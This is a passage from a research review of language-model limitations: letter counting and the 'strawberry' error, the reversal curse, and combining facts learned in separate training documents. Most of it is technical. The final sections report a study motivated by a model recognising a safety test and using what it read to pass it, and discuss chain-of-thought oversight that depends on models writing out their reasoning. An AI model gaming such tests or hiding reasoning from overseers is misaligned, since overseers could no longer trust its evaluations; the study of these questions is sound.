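
In 2020, Branwen blamed tokens for GPT-3's trouble with anagrams. In August 2021, Itzhak and Levy set out to disprove the idea that a model working with tokens "should be oblivious to the spelling of each token" in *Models In a Spelling Bee*.

McCoy and colleagues made a weaker claim in September 2023. They suggested that GPT models encode the spelling of their tokens but may be less able to use this information than a model that receives every character, which would make letter-by-letter tasks harder. They also cited two papers from earlier that year that found GPT-4 was bad at counting.

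Six months before the Mastodon post, Lee and Lim (2024) took a more pessimistic view in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*. They argued that a model trained only on text may never learn some facts about how words look and sound, and that more data about spelling would not easily fix this. They gave models ten sorting tasks, such as separating sentences that start with a vowel from those that don't. Guessing would score 50%, and six commercial models averaged between 45% and 60% even after seeing 50 examples. Asking for a chain of thought generally lowered their scores.

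However, the prompts never stated the rule for sorting, so a model could fail just because it didn't work out the rule. Lee and Lim left the rule out on purpose, because they thought a model that knew it could chain together memorised facts, for example that "elephant" starts with E and that E is a vowel. But without the rule, the tests are little evidence of whether a model can count letters when asked. Lee and Lim also could not explain why GPT-4o did much better than the six other models.

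None of these works predicted the "strawberry" error specifically, but they gave readers good reason to test models with similar questions.

### Models can usually spell

Models can spell words that are a single token, so tokens do not hide letters completely. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 such words. GPT-4 got 99.9% right, and its only mistake was "beckend" for "backend". GPT-3.5 got 99.8% right, if we accept answers with hyphens instead of spaces between the letters.

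Itzhak and Levy tested whether GPT-2's embeddings contain information about spelling by training a small network to write out a token's letters from its embedding alone. After training on 32,000 tokens, the network spelled 32.9% of new ones perfectly. With random embeddings, it spelled none. Some of the success came from related words, since a network trained on "dog" can spell "dogs" more easily. Removing close relatives of the test words from the training set lowered the figure to 16.5%.

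Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. Their probe scored 93.7 out of 100 on GPT-J's embeddings, against 48.4 on random ones. They think models learn this in several ways. One is through grammar, because about 12% of English words contain a "y" but 85% of adverbs do. Another is that the tokenizer splits related words differently, which gives a model clues about what the pieces have in common. But a probe like this can only show that the embedding of "berry" records an r, not that it records two.

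More recent work suggests that models don't have the full spelling ready when they read a token. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, found that an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model correctly spelled 94.4% of nearly 20,000 tokens. Their probe could identify the first letter from the embeddings more than 80% of the time, but it did worse on each later letter. Nearly all the letters became detectable only in the network's later layers, while the model was writing the word out.

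This could explain why a model can spell a word but miscount its letters when it has to give the number immediately. The link is a guess, because Hiraoka and Inui did not test counting. But they cite earlier findings that models often can't identify the letter at a given position, even when they spell well.

### Hidden letters or weak counting?

Fu and colleagues gave eight models 10,000 words and asked them to count each letter without writing out any steps. An error on any letter made the answer for that word wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half.

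They then checked which features of a word went with errors. Their measure of repetition is the number of letters minus the number of different letters. "Unbelievable", for example, has 12 letters but only 8 different ones, so it scores 4. These are the rank correlations across the eight models:

| Feature of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | −0.05 to 0.02 |
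| How common its tokens are | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

Surprisingly, common words were no easier than rare ones, even though frequency matters a lot for facts and arithmetic. If the models had memorised each word's letter count, they should have done better on words that appeared more often in training.

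The models seldom reported letters that weren't in the word, and they were fairly good at counting letters that occurred once. They did much worse on letters that occurred two or three times, usually undercounting them, as with "strawberry".

Fu and colleagues also compared letters that occur twice in one token with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. They found similar error rates and concluded that tokenization is not the main problem. But the model has to recall how its tokens are spelled in both cases, so the comparison shows only that the boundaries between tokens matter little. The models might still have done much better if they had received individual letters instead of tokens. We also can't learn from this study how well the models handle "strawberry" itself, because the prompt used that word, with the correct counts, as its example.

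Another way to separate the explanations is to give models counting tasks that don't require spelling. When McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of words to count, it still made mistakes, and it was slightly better at counting emojis than letters. This suggests GPT-4 was weak at counting in general. But these lists had up to 100 items, and a model that miscounts 83 items could still count three reliably.

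A preference for common numbers may also contribute. It seems to be why GPT-4 counted 29 letters as 30, and Fu and colleagues suggest something similar for words. Most letters occur in a word once or not at all, so a model may favour those counts. This fits the low counts for repeated letters, but doesn't fully explain the answer of two for "strawberry", since a model that simply chose the most common count would answer one.

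Letters that are common in English were harder to count in Fu's study, probably because they repeat more often within words. But *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) reports a similar pattern in random strings of z, b, r and e, where all four letters appear about equally often, so repetition can't explain that result. The paper suggests that a letter's frequency in ordinary text affects how well its embedding works for counting, but this explanation is still speculative.

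### Giving the model the letters

If models miscount letters because the letters are hidden from them, writing the letters out should help. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) reports that GPT-4 or GPT-4o gives the right answer when asked to list the letters of "strawberry" and then count the r's in the list. This is only one word, but GPT-4 also needed to write out the letters to do well on ciphers.

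A model can miscount letters even after writing them out. *REL* (2024) gives an example from a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason. The model spelled "strawberry" correctly as S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, but picked out "R-R-Y" as the r's and answered two. Every letter was available by then, so hidden letters can't explain the mistake.

A model can also misspell a word and still give the right count. In an example from *To Think or Not to Think* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ left out an r when it spelled the word, but still concluded that there were three. It can't have got that answer just by counting the letters it had written. Boman proposes testing this systematically by inserting a wrong letter into the steps and seeing whether the final count changes.

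Rabe and colleagues gave a model information about spelling without changing its tokenizer. They assigned an embedding to each byte (one English letter is one byte), adjusted it for the letter's position in the token, and added up the results for up to 16 bytes. They then averaged this sum, suitably scaled, with the token's normal embedding:

$$e_{\text{bee}} = \frac{e_{\text{tok}} + e_{\text{chars}}}{2}$$

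They trained two models of just over 900 million parameters on the same text in the same order, one with this addition and one without. These are their scores on common English words and words from a larger list:

| Task | Normal embeddings | With spelling |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

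This is the best evidence that hidden letters cause some counting errors, because the two models differ only in their embeddings. But the model with spelling information still got nearly three quarters of the counts wrong, so it had other problems. Both models were very weak by current standards, solving fewer than 2% of a standard set of school mathematics problems. A larger model might make much better use of the same information.

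Itzhak and Levy had tried something similar in 2021. They began training RoBERTa, a language model, from embeddings that already contained each token's spelling, and found that it soon predicted text no better than a normal one. Training could overwrite those embeddings, whereas Rabe and colleagues built the spelling into the model permanently. Itzhak and Levy also didn't test whether the model became better at counting.

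A model that reads bytes instead of tokens, as ByT5 does, would be a more complete test. It wouldn't need to remember how tokens are spelled, but it would still have to count, so we should expect it to make fewer errors, though still some. Rabe and colleagues note that character-level models can match token-based ones trained on the same data, but need far more computing power because their sequences are much longer.

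### Why newer models do better

Many models now answer the original question correctly. A change of tokenizer is unlikely to be the main reason. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word differently from GPT-4's, but both keep "berry" in one piece, and listing the letters first still helped both models.

Reasoning seems to help. According to the *Primer*, o1-preview took around 22 seconds to reach the right answer. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows a Microsoft model correctly working out that one needs three strawberries to collect nine r's.

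The wrong answer can still interfere with the reasoning. In a transcript from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a model found r's at positions 3, 8 and 9 of "strawberry", then wrote that it must be wrong because it remembered two. It checked the spelling repeatedly before settling on three. In a similar case from *Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025), a model counted four r's in the misspelling "strawberrry", then considered whether the user had meant the normal spelling.

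Some models may have learned the answer to this question. Web pages and research papers have repeated it many times since 2024, and developers may also have trained models on it deliberately. Rabe and colleagues report that recent models still get small variations of the question wrong, though they give only a few examples. We would expect these errors if the models had memorised the answer instead of learning to count letters, but the wording of a variation could also cause them.

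To measure how much reasoning helps, researchers would need to test the same model on thousands of words with and without reasoning. No such results seem to be available for the leading models of 2026.

### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** Branwen blamed tokens for failures on letter tasks in 2020, after seeing GPT-3 fail at them. The explanation of the "strawberry" error was therefore ready four years before the example became famous, but nobody seems to have predicted that particular error. McCoy and colleagues' prediction about common numbers came before "strawberry" too, though after others had found that GPT-4 counted badly.

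2. **When did someone test it?** Itzhak and Levy tested whether models know their tokens' spelling in 2021. Fu and colleagues published the large study of counting in December 2024, four months after the Mastodon post. The controlled test of spelling information came in January 2026.

3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** The claim about hidden letters rests on the tokenizer. A preference for common numbers would come from the loss and the data. It is less clear why models count badly even when they can see the items. Fu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that links the limit to the size of parts of the network, but many current models are already large enough to avoid it.

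4. **What did the first test show?** It refuted the strong claim that a model which reads tokens can know nothing about spelling. The study of counting then showed that repeated letters cause most of the trouble, without settling how much of that trouble comes from tokens.

5. **How does it stand in 2026?** Tokens don't make letter counting impossible. They do make it harder, at least in the small models that Rabe and colleagues trained. "Strawberry" itself has become a poor test, because a correct answer may come from memory. Unfamiliar words and invented strings with repeated letters would be better.

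## Facts learned in one direction only: the reversal curse

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) suspected that the cause was the order of words in the training text. They claimed that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn to answer with A when asked about B. Tokenization is an unlikely cause, because the model could read and write both names.

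### Invented people, taught in one order

The team needed facts that could not have been in any model's pretraining data, so they had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then fine-tuned GPT-3, training the existing model further on a small set of new documents. The name always came first for 30 of the facts, and the description for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept its order. A further 30 facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that people reverse such sentences.

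These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to exact-match scoring, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

A score of zero could hide partial learning, so the team also measured how probable the right name was when the prompt gave the description. They compared this with the probability of a wrong name from the same training set, because training on any set of names tends to make all of them more probable. They did this three times for each of four sizes of GPT-3 and found no statistically significant difference in any of the twelve runs. In eleven runs, the wrong name was on average slightly more probable than the right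 one.

Berglund and colleagues then tried to eliminate the failure by changing the training settings, switching to Meta's Llama-1, and enlarging the training set to 40,000 documents. They also replaced the facts with instructions about how to answer certain questions. Llama-1 models followed over 80% of the instructions that gave the question before the answer, but under 7% of those that gave the answer first.

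The training facts should be reversible because each description was meant to fit only one person, unlike "an apple is red", which doesn't imply that red is an apple. Berglund and colleagues accept that the model could have inferred the reverse facts but given a low probability to text stating them. But people often write such facts in both orders, and 30 of the training facts appeared in both, so a good predictor should have made the right name at least a little more probable.

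Fine-tuning on a few thousand short documents also differs from pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this difference by training models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography started with the person's full name, and the models could not name a person from the other details. Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated how much individual training examples influenced the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples with A before B did far more to make a model continue A with B than examples with B before A. They found the same for translation from English into Mandarin. Their method relies on several approximations, but its results agree with the experiments on invented people.

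### Celebrities and their parents

The Tom Cruise example comes from a second experiment. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified them 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent and asked for a child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though they counted an answer as correct if any of ten attempts was right.

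This is weaker evidence, mainly because GPT-4's training data are secret. Berglund and colleagues guess that the celebrity's name comes before the parent's more often in the text, but they could not check. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out personal information, and the researchers warn that slightly different wording could raise the score. To rule out the privacy explanation, they tested Llama-1 models that had only been pretrained, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

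Fame also complicates the comparison between the two directions. Kandpal and colleagues found that models know a fact better when more documents mention both of the names in it. That count is the same whichever name the question gives, but one name may be much more familiar to the model than the other. A model has seen "Tom Cruise" in a huge variety of text and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" in very little, so her name may be a poor cue regardless of word order. The first experiment avoids this problem because all the invented people in its test questions had appeared equally often in training.

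### What a training step rewards

Write $n$ for a name and $d$ for a description. If a training sentence gives the name first, its cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log p(n) - \log p(d \mid n)$$

When a training sentence gives a name $n$ before a description $d$, the loss includes a term for $p(d \mid n)$ (leaving out the words in between). The reverse question depends on $p(n \mid d)$, which does not appear in the loss. The training step therefore rewards the model for predicting the description from the name, but not the reverse.

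This doesn't yet prove that the model will fail. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(n \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid n)\,p(n)}{\sum_{n'} p(d \mid n')\,p(n')}$$

where the sum runs over all the names. So a model that has learned the facts in one direction does contain the information needed for the other. A program could extract it by trying each name in turn and checking which one makes the description most probable. But the model has to produce the name at once, and nothing in its training has taught it to carry out such a search.

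Predicting the failure therefore also requires a premise about how training changes the network. Berglund and colleagues suggest that a training step on "A is B" may add information about B to the network's representation of A. They call the step "myopic" because it depends only on how well the model has just predicted B from A, so it may not alter the representation of B, even though that would also make sense. They offer this explanation as a sketch and admit that a model could in principle learn to store facts symmetrically.

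Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the argument exact for a one-layer Transformer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) builds on their result. One can think of the facts stored in such a network as a table $Y$, where $Y_{B,A}$ is how strongly A in the input supports B in the output. Training on "A is B" raises $Y_{B,A}$, but the reverse question uses a different entry, $Y_{A,B}$, which this training does not raise. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 while the probability of the reverse answer stays no better than a guess. Large models have dozens of layers, so the proof makes the explanation plausible for them but does not establish it.

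The failure disappears when the prompt contains the fact. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sentence about one of the invented people, along with three worked examples, and asked for the fact in reverse. The smallest model scored 96.7% in one direction, and every other score was 100%. A Transformer can use all the earlier text when it predicts a token, so here it only has to find the sentence and copy the other name. It doesn't need $Y_{A,B}$ or anything like it. GPT-3 could evidently reverse a sentence in its prompt, but it couldn't retrieve the fact from its parameters when the question ran in the opposite direction from training.

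### Who expected it

The paper credits Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland with discovering the reversal curse while they were working on an earlier project. Meng and colleagues had already seen a similar failure in a method for editing individual facts inside a model, where an edit in one direction did not carry over to the other. At least one ChatGPT user had noticed it too. The chatbot told them that the physicist Ed Witten had never won a Fields Medal, but included him when they asked who had won it in 1990.

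The work of Grosse and colleagues comes closest to predicting the reversal curse in advance. Berglund and colleagues write that this work seems to imply that a model trained on a fact in one direction would not generalise to the other. But the two projects ran at about the same time, and Berglund and colleagues drew the implication themselves.

When the paper came out, readers disagreed about whether its result was surprising. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, argued on 24 September 2023 that it was to be expected. On his account, a model stores "A is B" as an entry in a lookup table that recognises A as an input and produces B as an output. Recognising a name and producing it happen in different parts of the network, so an entry for the opposite direction would need different parameters, and training on "A is B" does not create one. Another participant in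 the same online discussion would have "confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models", having assumed that training compresses facts into abstract associations that a model can express in many ways.

Nanda's account is convincing, and later theory supports it, but he gave it after seeing the result. The other reader's assumption was also reasonable. Branwen had expected models to learn rhymes pair by pair, but McLaughlin and colleagues later found that Llama 3.2 had learned something more general about vowels. The loss is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from the loss alone when a model will store separate entries and when it will find a common structure.

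The discussion produced one real prediction, about how to remove the failure. Nanda couldn't think of a fix. Branwen asked why nobody had tried the most obvious one, reversing some of the training text. He argued that models read in one direction only because developers set them up that way, and that predicting the previous token is as legitimate a task as predicting the next. If a text is full of questions like "Who won the Fields Medal in 1990?" followed by "Ed Witten", reversing it puts Witten first. Similarly, he thought he could recite the alphabet backwards fluently if he had sung it backwards as often as forwards. He doubted that training on reversed text would cost much.

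Nanda agreed that this would work but thought it sidestepped the interesting question. Similarly, one of the paper's co-authors said the team had been looking for a case where a model infers the reverse fact without ever seeing it in that order, not for a practical workaround.

### Training on reversed text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (March 2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the idea by training models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, with the usual next-token loss.

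How well training on reversed text works depends on which units are reversed. If the order of all the words is reversed, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", and the model has to turn the name round again to answer a normal question. In a test with made-up code names, word-by-word reversal gave 95.8% accuracy on reverse questions when each name had two words, but only 2.0% when it had five. Reversing the text while keeping each name intact gave 100% in both cases. So did cutting the text into random chunks and reversing their order, as long as the chunks could be long enough to hold a whole name.

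Golovneva and colleagues then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the invented people from the original experiment. These are its scores on reverse questions:

| Training | Facts taught name first | Facts taught description first |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text only | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| With reversed text, names kept intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| With reversed text, in random chunks | 99.0% | 70.0% |

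Branwen was right about this, although the effect was much smaller in pretraining. The team pretrained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with a model trained on two trillion tokens in the normal direction. When they gave the models a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the best reversed training raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6%, and from 3.9% to 10.4% with ten attempts. The model was small and did badly on the forward questions too, so a large improvement was unlikely. It averaged 47.6% on standard benchmarks, slightly below the 49.4% for normal training with the same amount of computing.

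Golovneva and colleagues repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's biography test with reversed training. The models now named the person almost every time when given all the details of someone's life, but still almost never when given only a date of birth. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together rather than from a single detail.

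### Filling in blanks

Reversing the text changes the data. One can also leave the text alone and change what the model has to predict. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, did this with GLM, a family of models that can train in two ways. One is ordinary next-token prediction. The other hides a stretch of text and has the model fill it in, using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned GLM on the invented people, with the name always first:

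| Model | Training task | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Next token | 69.3% | 0% |
| GLM, 2 billion parameters | Filling in | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Next token | 72.0% | 0% |
| GLM, 10 billion parameters | Filling in | 63.3% | 74.0% |

This is the clearest evidence that the training task causes the failure, because each pair of rows has the same starting model and the same facts. The comparison isn't quite perfect, since filling in also lets the model use later words during training, which next-token prediction doesn't allow. Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama to a similar task, and its accuracy on reverse questions rose by about 70 percentage points.

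But seeing the text on both sides of a hidden word is not enough. Golovneva and colleagues note that models like Google's BERT, which also learn by filling in hidden words, still showed the reversal curse in earlier tests. An experiment in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) may help to explain why. They trained BERT on invented celebrities, half of whom appeared in both orders, and it answered 86.4% of the reverse questions correctly. When they never hid the celebrity's name, so that BERT never had to predict it, the score fell to 0%.

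Google's Gemma 3 also reached a reverse score of 45.0% while still being trained by next-token prediction. Each full sentence came after a copy of itself with some words blanked out, so the model had already seen the description in the copy when it predicted the name in the full sentence. This suggests that the reversal curse comes less from predicting one token at a time than from never having to predict the name after seeing the description.

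Coda-Forno and colleagues also examined the internal states of models that had learned to reverse facts. The states for the two directions of a fact were far apart, though they should have been similar if the model stored the fact only once. A simple classifier also could not reliably distinguish a fact and its reverse from certain other pairs of facts. The researchers conclude that the models probably store two separate entries. This fits Nanda's picture of a lookup table, though the researchers could rule out only simple, linear connections between the entries.

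Jeon and colleagues, who study masked diffusion models, point out a gap in the usual explanation. These models learn to restore randomly hidden tokens, and they write by gradually filling in a blank text. Suppose such a model trains on "A is B" with A hidden. It learns to predict A when the blank comes before B. The reverse question puts the blank after B, a position the model never trained on for this fact, so the usual explanation leaves unclear why the training should help.

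Their answer uses the table $Y$ again. Filling in the blank with A raises $Y_{A,B}$, because the slope of the loss is negative:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{A,B}} \le -\alpha\,(1 - p(A)) < 0$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight from the blank to B. The reverse question uses the same entry $Y_{A,B}$, multiplied by a different attention weight. Learning the fact in one direction therefore helps with the reverse question if the model still attends to B when B is on the other side, which depends on how the network represents position.

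Experiments with one-layer models supported this. After training in one order only, masked diffusion models answered between 34% and 56% of reverse questions correctly, depending on text length, while next-token models answered none. With ten-token texts, changing how the network encoded position raised the reverse score from 11.5% to 99.8% on the same data and training task. Architecture therefore matters as well as the loss, at least in models this small. In LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, the probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily during training in one direction, but stayed below that of the forward answer.

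### Choosing the answer from a list

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, asked whether models fail to understand the reverse fact or only fail to recall it. They fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on the invented people. They then gave each description and asked for the name, either as an open question or with four names to choose from:

| Order in training | Open question | Multiple choice |
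|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 0.3% to 3.9% | 64.8% to 78.3% |
| Description, then name | 84.6% to 94.2% | 22.3% to 31.4% |

Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so the models did no better than chance on facts they could recall without the list. They did well on facts they could not recall.

The likely reason is that the models recall facts starting from names. When Lin and colleagues told them to write down a relevant fact before choosing, most of the facts they wrote started with a name. A model that has learned "name, then description" can recall the description for each name on the list and see which one matches. This is the search that Bayes' rule calls for, with only four candidates. The search fails if the model learned the description first, because it can't recall the description from the name. One Llama 2 model had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed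 an underwater symphony, but when given the list, it credited the symphony to Xavier Pendleton.

Lin and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that models understand that A and B are the same but lack backward recall. They seem right about backward recall, but the claim about understanding needs more evidence, because a model could pick the right name by forward recall alone, without representing the fact as reversible. Either way, the original claim is too broad, since a model trained on "A is B" can often use the fact when B comes first, provided that A also appears in its context.

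### The "identity bridge"

All the successful training methods so far make the model predict A with B in view. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, claim that this isn't necessary. They kept ordinary next-token training and added sentences that seem to contain no information. For a couple called Alice and Bob, the training questions and answers were:

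- "The name of Alice's husband is?" Bob. (This appeared six times.)
- "The wife of Alice's husband is?" Alice.
- "The name of Bob is?" Bob.

The test question was "The wife of Bob is?", and no training example put Bob before Alice. A one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model fine-tuned on 100 such couples got about 50% right with the extra sentences and about 0% without them.

To see why empty sentences might help, take a table with a single couple. The rows are the outputs Alice and Bob, and the columns are the inputs Alice and Bob, so the top right entry $x$ is the one the reverse question needs. Training on the forward fact alone requires only the bottom left entry. Adding the identity sentences fills in the diagonal:

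$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & x \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Ma and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, training a one-layer model favours the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of complexity equal to the sum of the matrix's singular values. For the first table, the norm is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest when $x$ is zero, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. For the second, it is 2.24 when $x$ is zero and 2 when $x$ is one. The simplest table that fits the training data now includes the reverse fact. (This example leaves out the words for "husband" and "wife", which the actual proof includes.)

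The remedy is unreliable in a real language model. When the training data used the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is? Alice", the model never learned the reverse facts. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% when they were three tokens long. It also varied between 12% and 55% depending on one training setting. The model also tended to copy the name from the question, answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

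Still, 50% is far above chance with 100 couples, and it counts against the view that next-token training can never produce a reverse fact that the text doesn't state. It doesn't show that ordinary pretraining does so, since few people write sentences like "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice."

### People, and newer models

People also find it harder to recall things backwards. Most of us are slower to recite the alphabet from Z to A, and psychologists have found the same with other memorised sequences. Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests the two work differently. Berglund and colleagues mention the similarity but know of no effect in people as stark as the one they found in language models. A person who has learned that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film will usually do better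 than chance when asked who directed it.

Reciting a sequence is a different task from answering a question about a fact, so these studies may not be the right comparison. One participant in the online discussion speculated that people learn in one direction, but when they memorise a fact they repeat it to themselves both ways, as a language student might say "casa, house, casa, house". A fairer test than the alphabet would be to ask one group to name Tom Cruise's mother and a different group to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Another participant predicted that people would show the same gap as GPT-4 on this test.

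Among newer models, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 still scored near 0% in reverse after ordinary next-token training. The Llama 3.2 model that Ma and colleagues used did no better without the extra sentences. Both models are small, and none of these experiments included a leading commercial model of 2025 or 2026. Such models may still have the weakness without users noticing, because their training text gives most well-known facts in both orders and many of them can search the web. A reasoning model might also avoid the problem by listing likely names and checking what it knows about each, as the smaller models seemed to do with multiple choice.

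### The five questions

1. **When did someone first state the claim?** Berglund and colleagues named the failure in September 2023, after two of them had stumbled on it, so the account of its cause is a retrospective explanation. Nobody seems to have put a prediction in writing beforehand, although the argument from the loss needed no information that was missing in 2020. The remedy is different. Branwen proposed reversed text, with his reasons, before the 2024 experiments that tried it.

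2. **When did someone test it?** The tests of the failure came with the claim, and Allen-Zhu and Li's independent ones followed within days. Lv and colleagues tested filling in blanks later in 2023, and Golovneva and colleagues tested reversed text in March 2024.

3. **Which part of the training did it rest on?** The failure rests on the loss, which in left-to-right training rewards only one direction, and on data that state a fact in only one order. Either can be changed to remove it. The work on masked diffusion adds that architecture affects how well a remedy carries over to the reverse question. The tokenizer has no part in the basic argument, though the identity bridge worked much better for names with fewer tokens.

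4. **What did the first test show?** For the failure, it showed a drop from as much as 96.7% to about zero, which is unusually stark for a claim about language models, and no sign of partial learning. The experiment on celebrities was much less conclusive. For the remedy, the first tests raised reverse accuracy from zero to as much as 99% on invented people whose names came first in training, but reversed pretraining brought only a small gain on real ones.

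5. **How does it stand in 2026?** The failure still appears in small models that learn a fact in one order by ordinary next-token training. As an impossibility claim about all next-token training it no longer holds, because of the identity bridge. Reversed text and filling in blanks both work, but they supply the missing direction and don't teach a model that facts are reversible. Whether the largest current models still fail on facts that their training text gives in only one order remains open, and invented facts would be the way to find out.

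## Combining facts learned in separate training documents

A model that learns a fact in one direction often can't use it in the other. It can also have trouble when a question needs two facts, even if it learned both in the right direction. Suppose one training document says that Russ is married to Hay, and another says that Hay was born in Showing, an invented city. The question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" needs both facts.

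Answering this takes in-context inference if both sentences are in the prompt, and out-of-context inference if the model saw them only in training. A chain of thought makes the second case much easier, because once the model has written "Hay", it only has to answer an ordinary question about Hay. In the hard version, the model must answer at once, so it has to find Hay, the "bridge" between the two facts, and use it without writing it down.

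This matters for AI safety because people can oversee a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought, but only if the model needs to write that reasoning down. A model that couldn't combine two facts without writing out the steps would probably have to write out any complicated planning too.

### Why the loss gives little reason to learn this

Write $a$ for Russ, $b$ for Hay and $c$ for Showing. Leaving out the other words, the loss on the two documents includes

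$$-\log p(b \mid a) - \log p(c \mid b)$$

The question depends on $p(c \mid a)$, which appears in neither term. As with the reversal curse, the model already has the information it needs. If the birthplace depends only on who the spouse is, then

$$p(c \mid a) = \sum_{b'} p(b' \mid a)\,p(c \mid b')$$

where the sum runs over everyone Russ might have married. A model that gave each fact a probability of 90% and did this sum would give Showing at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$. But neither document rewards it for doing the sum.

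A model that could combine the facts would be better at predicting some other text, such as a report that Russ and his wife had visited her home town. But few pairs of facts are combined in a sentence like that, and when they are, the model can lower its loss just as well by memorising the result.

The architecture adds another difficulty because a Transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, so it has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer than the second. If Russ's marriage is in layer 20 and Hay's birthplace is in layer 10, the model has already passed the layer with Hay's birthplace by the time it identifies Hay. A chain of thought avoids this because the network starts again from the first layer for each new token.

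### Acting on a description

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied out-of-context inference in *Taken out of context* to forecast when a model might recognise a safety test and use what it had read about the test to pass it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers in German. The training text had no examples of these seven chatbots' responses, and the test prompt gave only a chatbot's name and a question.

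When the training text repeated each description 300 times in the same words, the largest GPT-3 model followed at most 6% of them, compared with 2% before training. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the score rose to 17%. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that models trained from scratch memorised invented biographies almost perfectly but could not use them to answer questions about new people unless the training text varied its wording.

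In a harder test, one set of documents said that a company called Latent had made Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent. The best model scored 9% on average, but with a certain prompt GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time. The researchers could explain this success only if the models had combined the documents. Even small models could recite the descriptions, but larger ones were generally better at acting on them.

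A weak tendency like this can grow in later training. Berglund and colleagues rewarded a small Llama model with up to 1 point for a positive film review and 10 more for writing in German, which the prompt never mentioned. After 500 training steps, a model previously trained on documents about Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time, while a model without that training never learned to earn the bonus.

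### What people inferred from the reversal curse

In an online discussion in late 2023, one participant argued that a language model can't use a new theorem just from reading it. The model would need many examples of the theorem in use, because it "can't 'grok' it from just being told about it". The participant cited the reversal curse as proof and claimed that even an unlimited context would not remove this limit, because it came from how developers train models.

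Another participant cited the chatbot experiments in reply, where models did better at a task after training on only a description of it. The first participant was not convinced, because they thought the word "Pangolin" in the prompt just recalled the stored instruction. In the test with the company Latent, the training text had linked companies and chatbots in both orders, and the score was still only 9%. They would have been impressed by a model that trained on "you only talk German" and then spoke German whatever the prompt.

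Others objected that models did generalise in this way, though badly, and that the difference between zero and nearly zero mattered. Another participant blamed a lack of depth, and suspected that a recurrent model, which applies the same layers repeatedly, could reverse a fact internally.

A co-author of the reversal paper made a narrower claim, writing of in-context and out-of-context reasoning that "models can be human-like in the former but not the latter". The co-author was describing a measured failure and offered only a hunch about what it might reveal. The claim about theorems generalized from one failure in the models of 2023 to everything trained in the same way.

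### Inferring a fact that no document states

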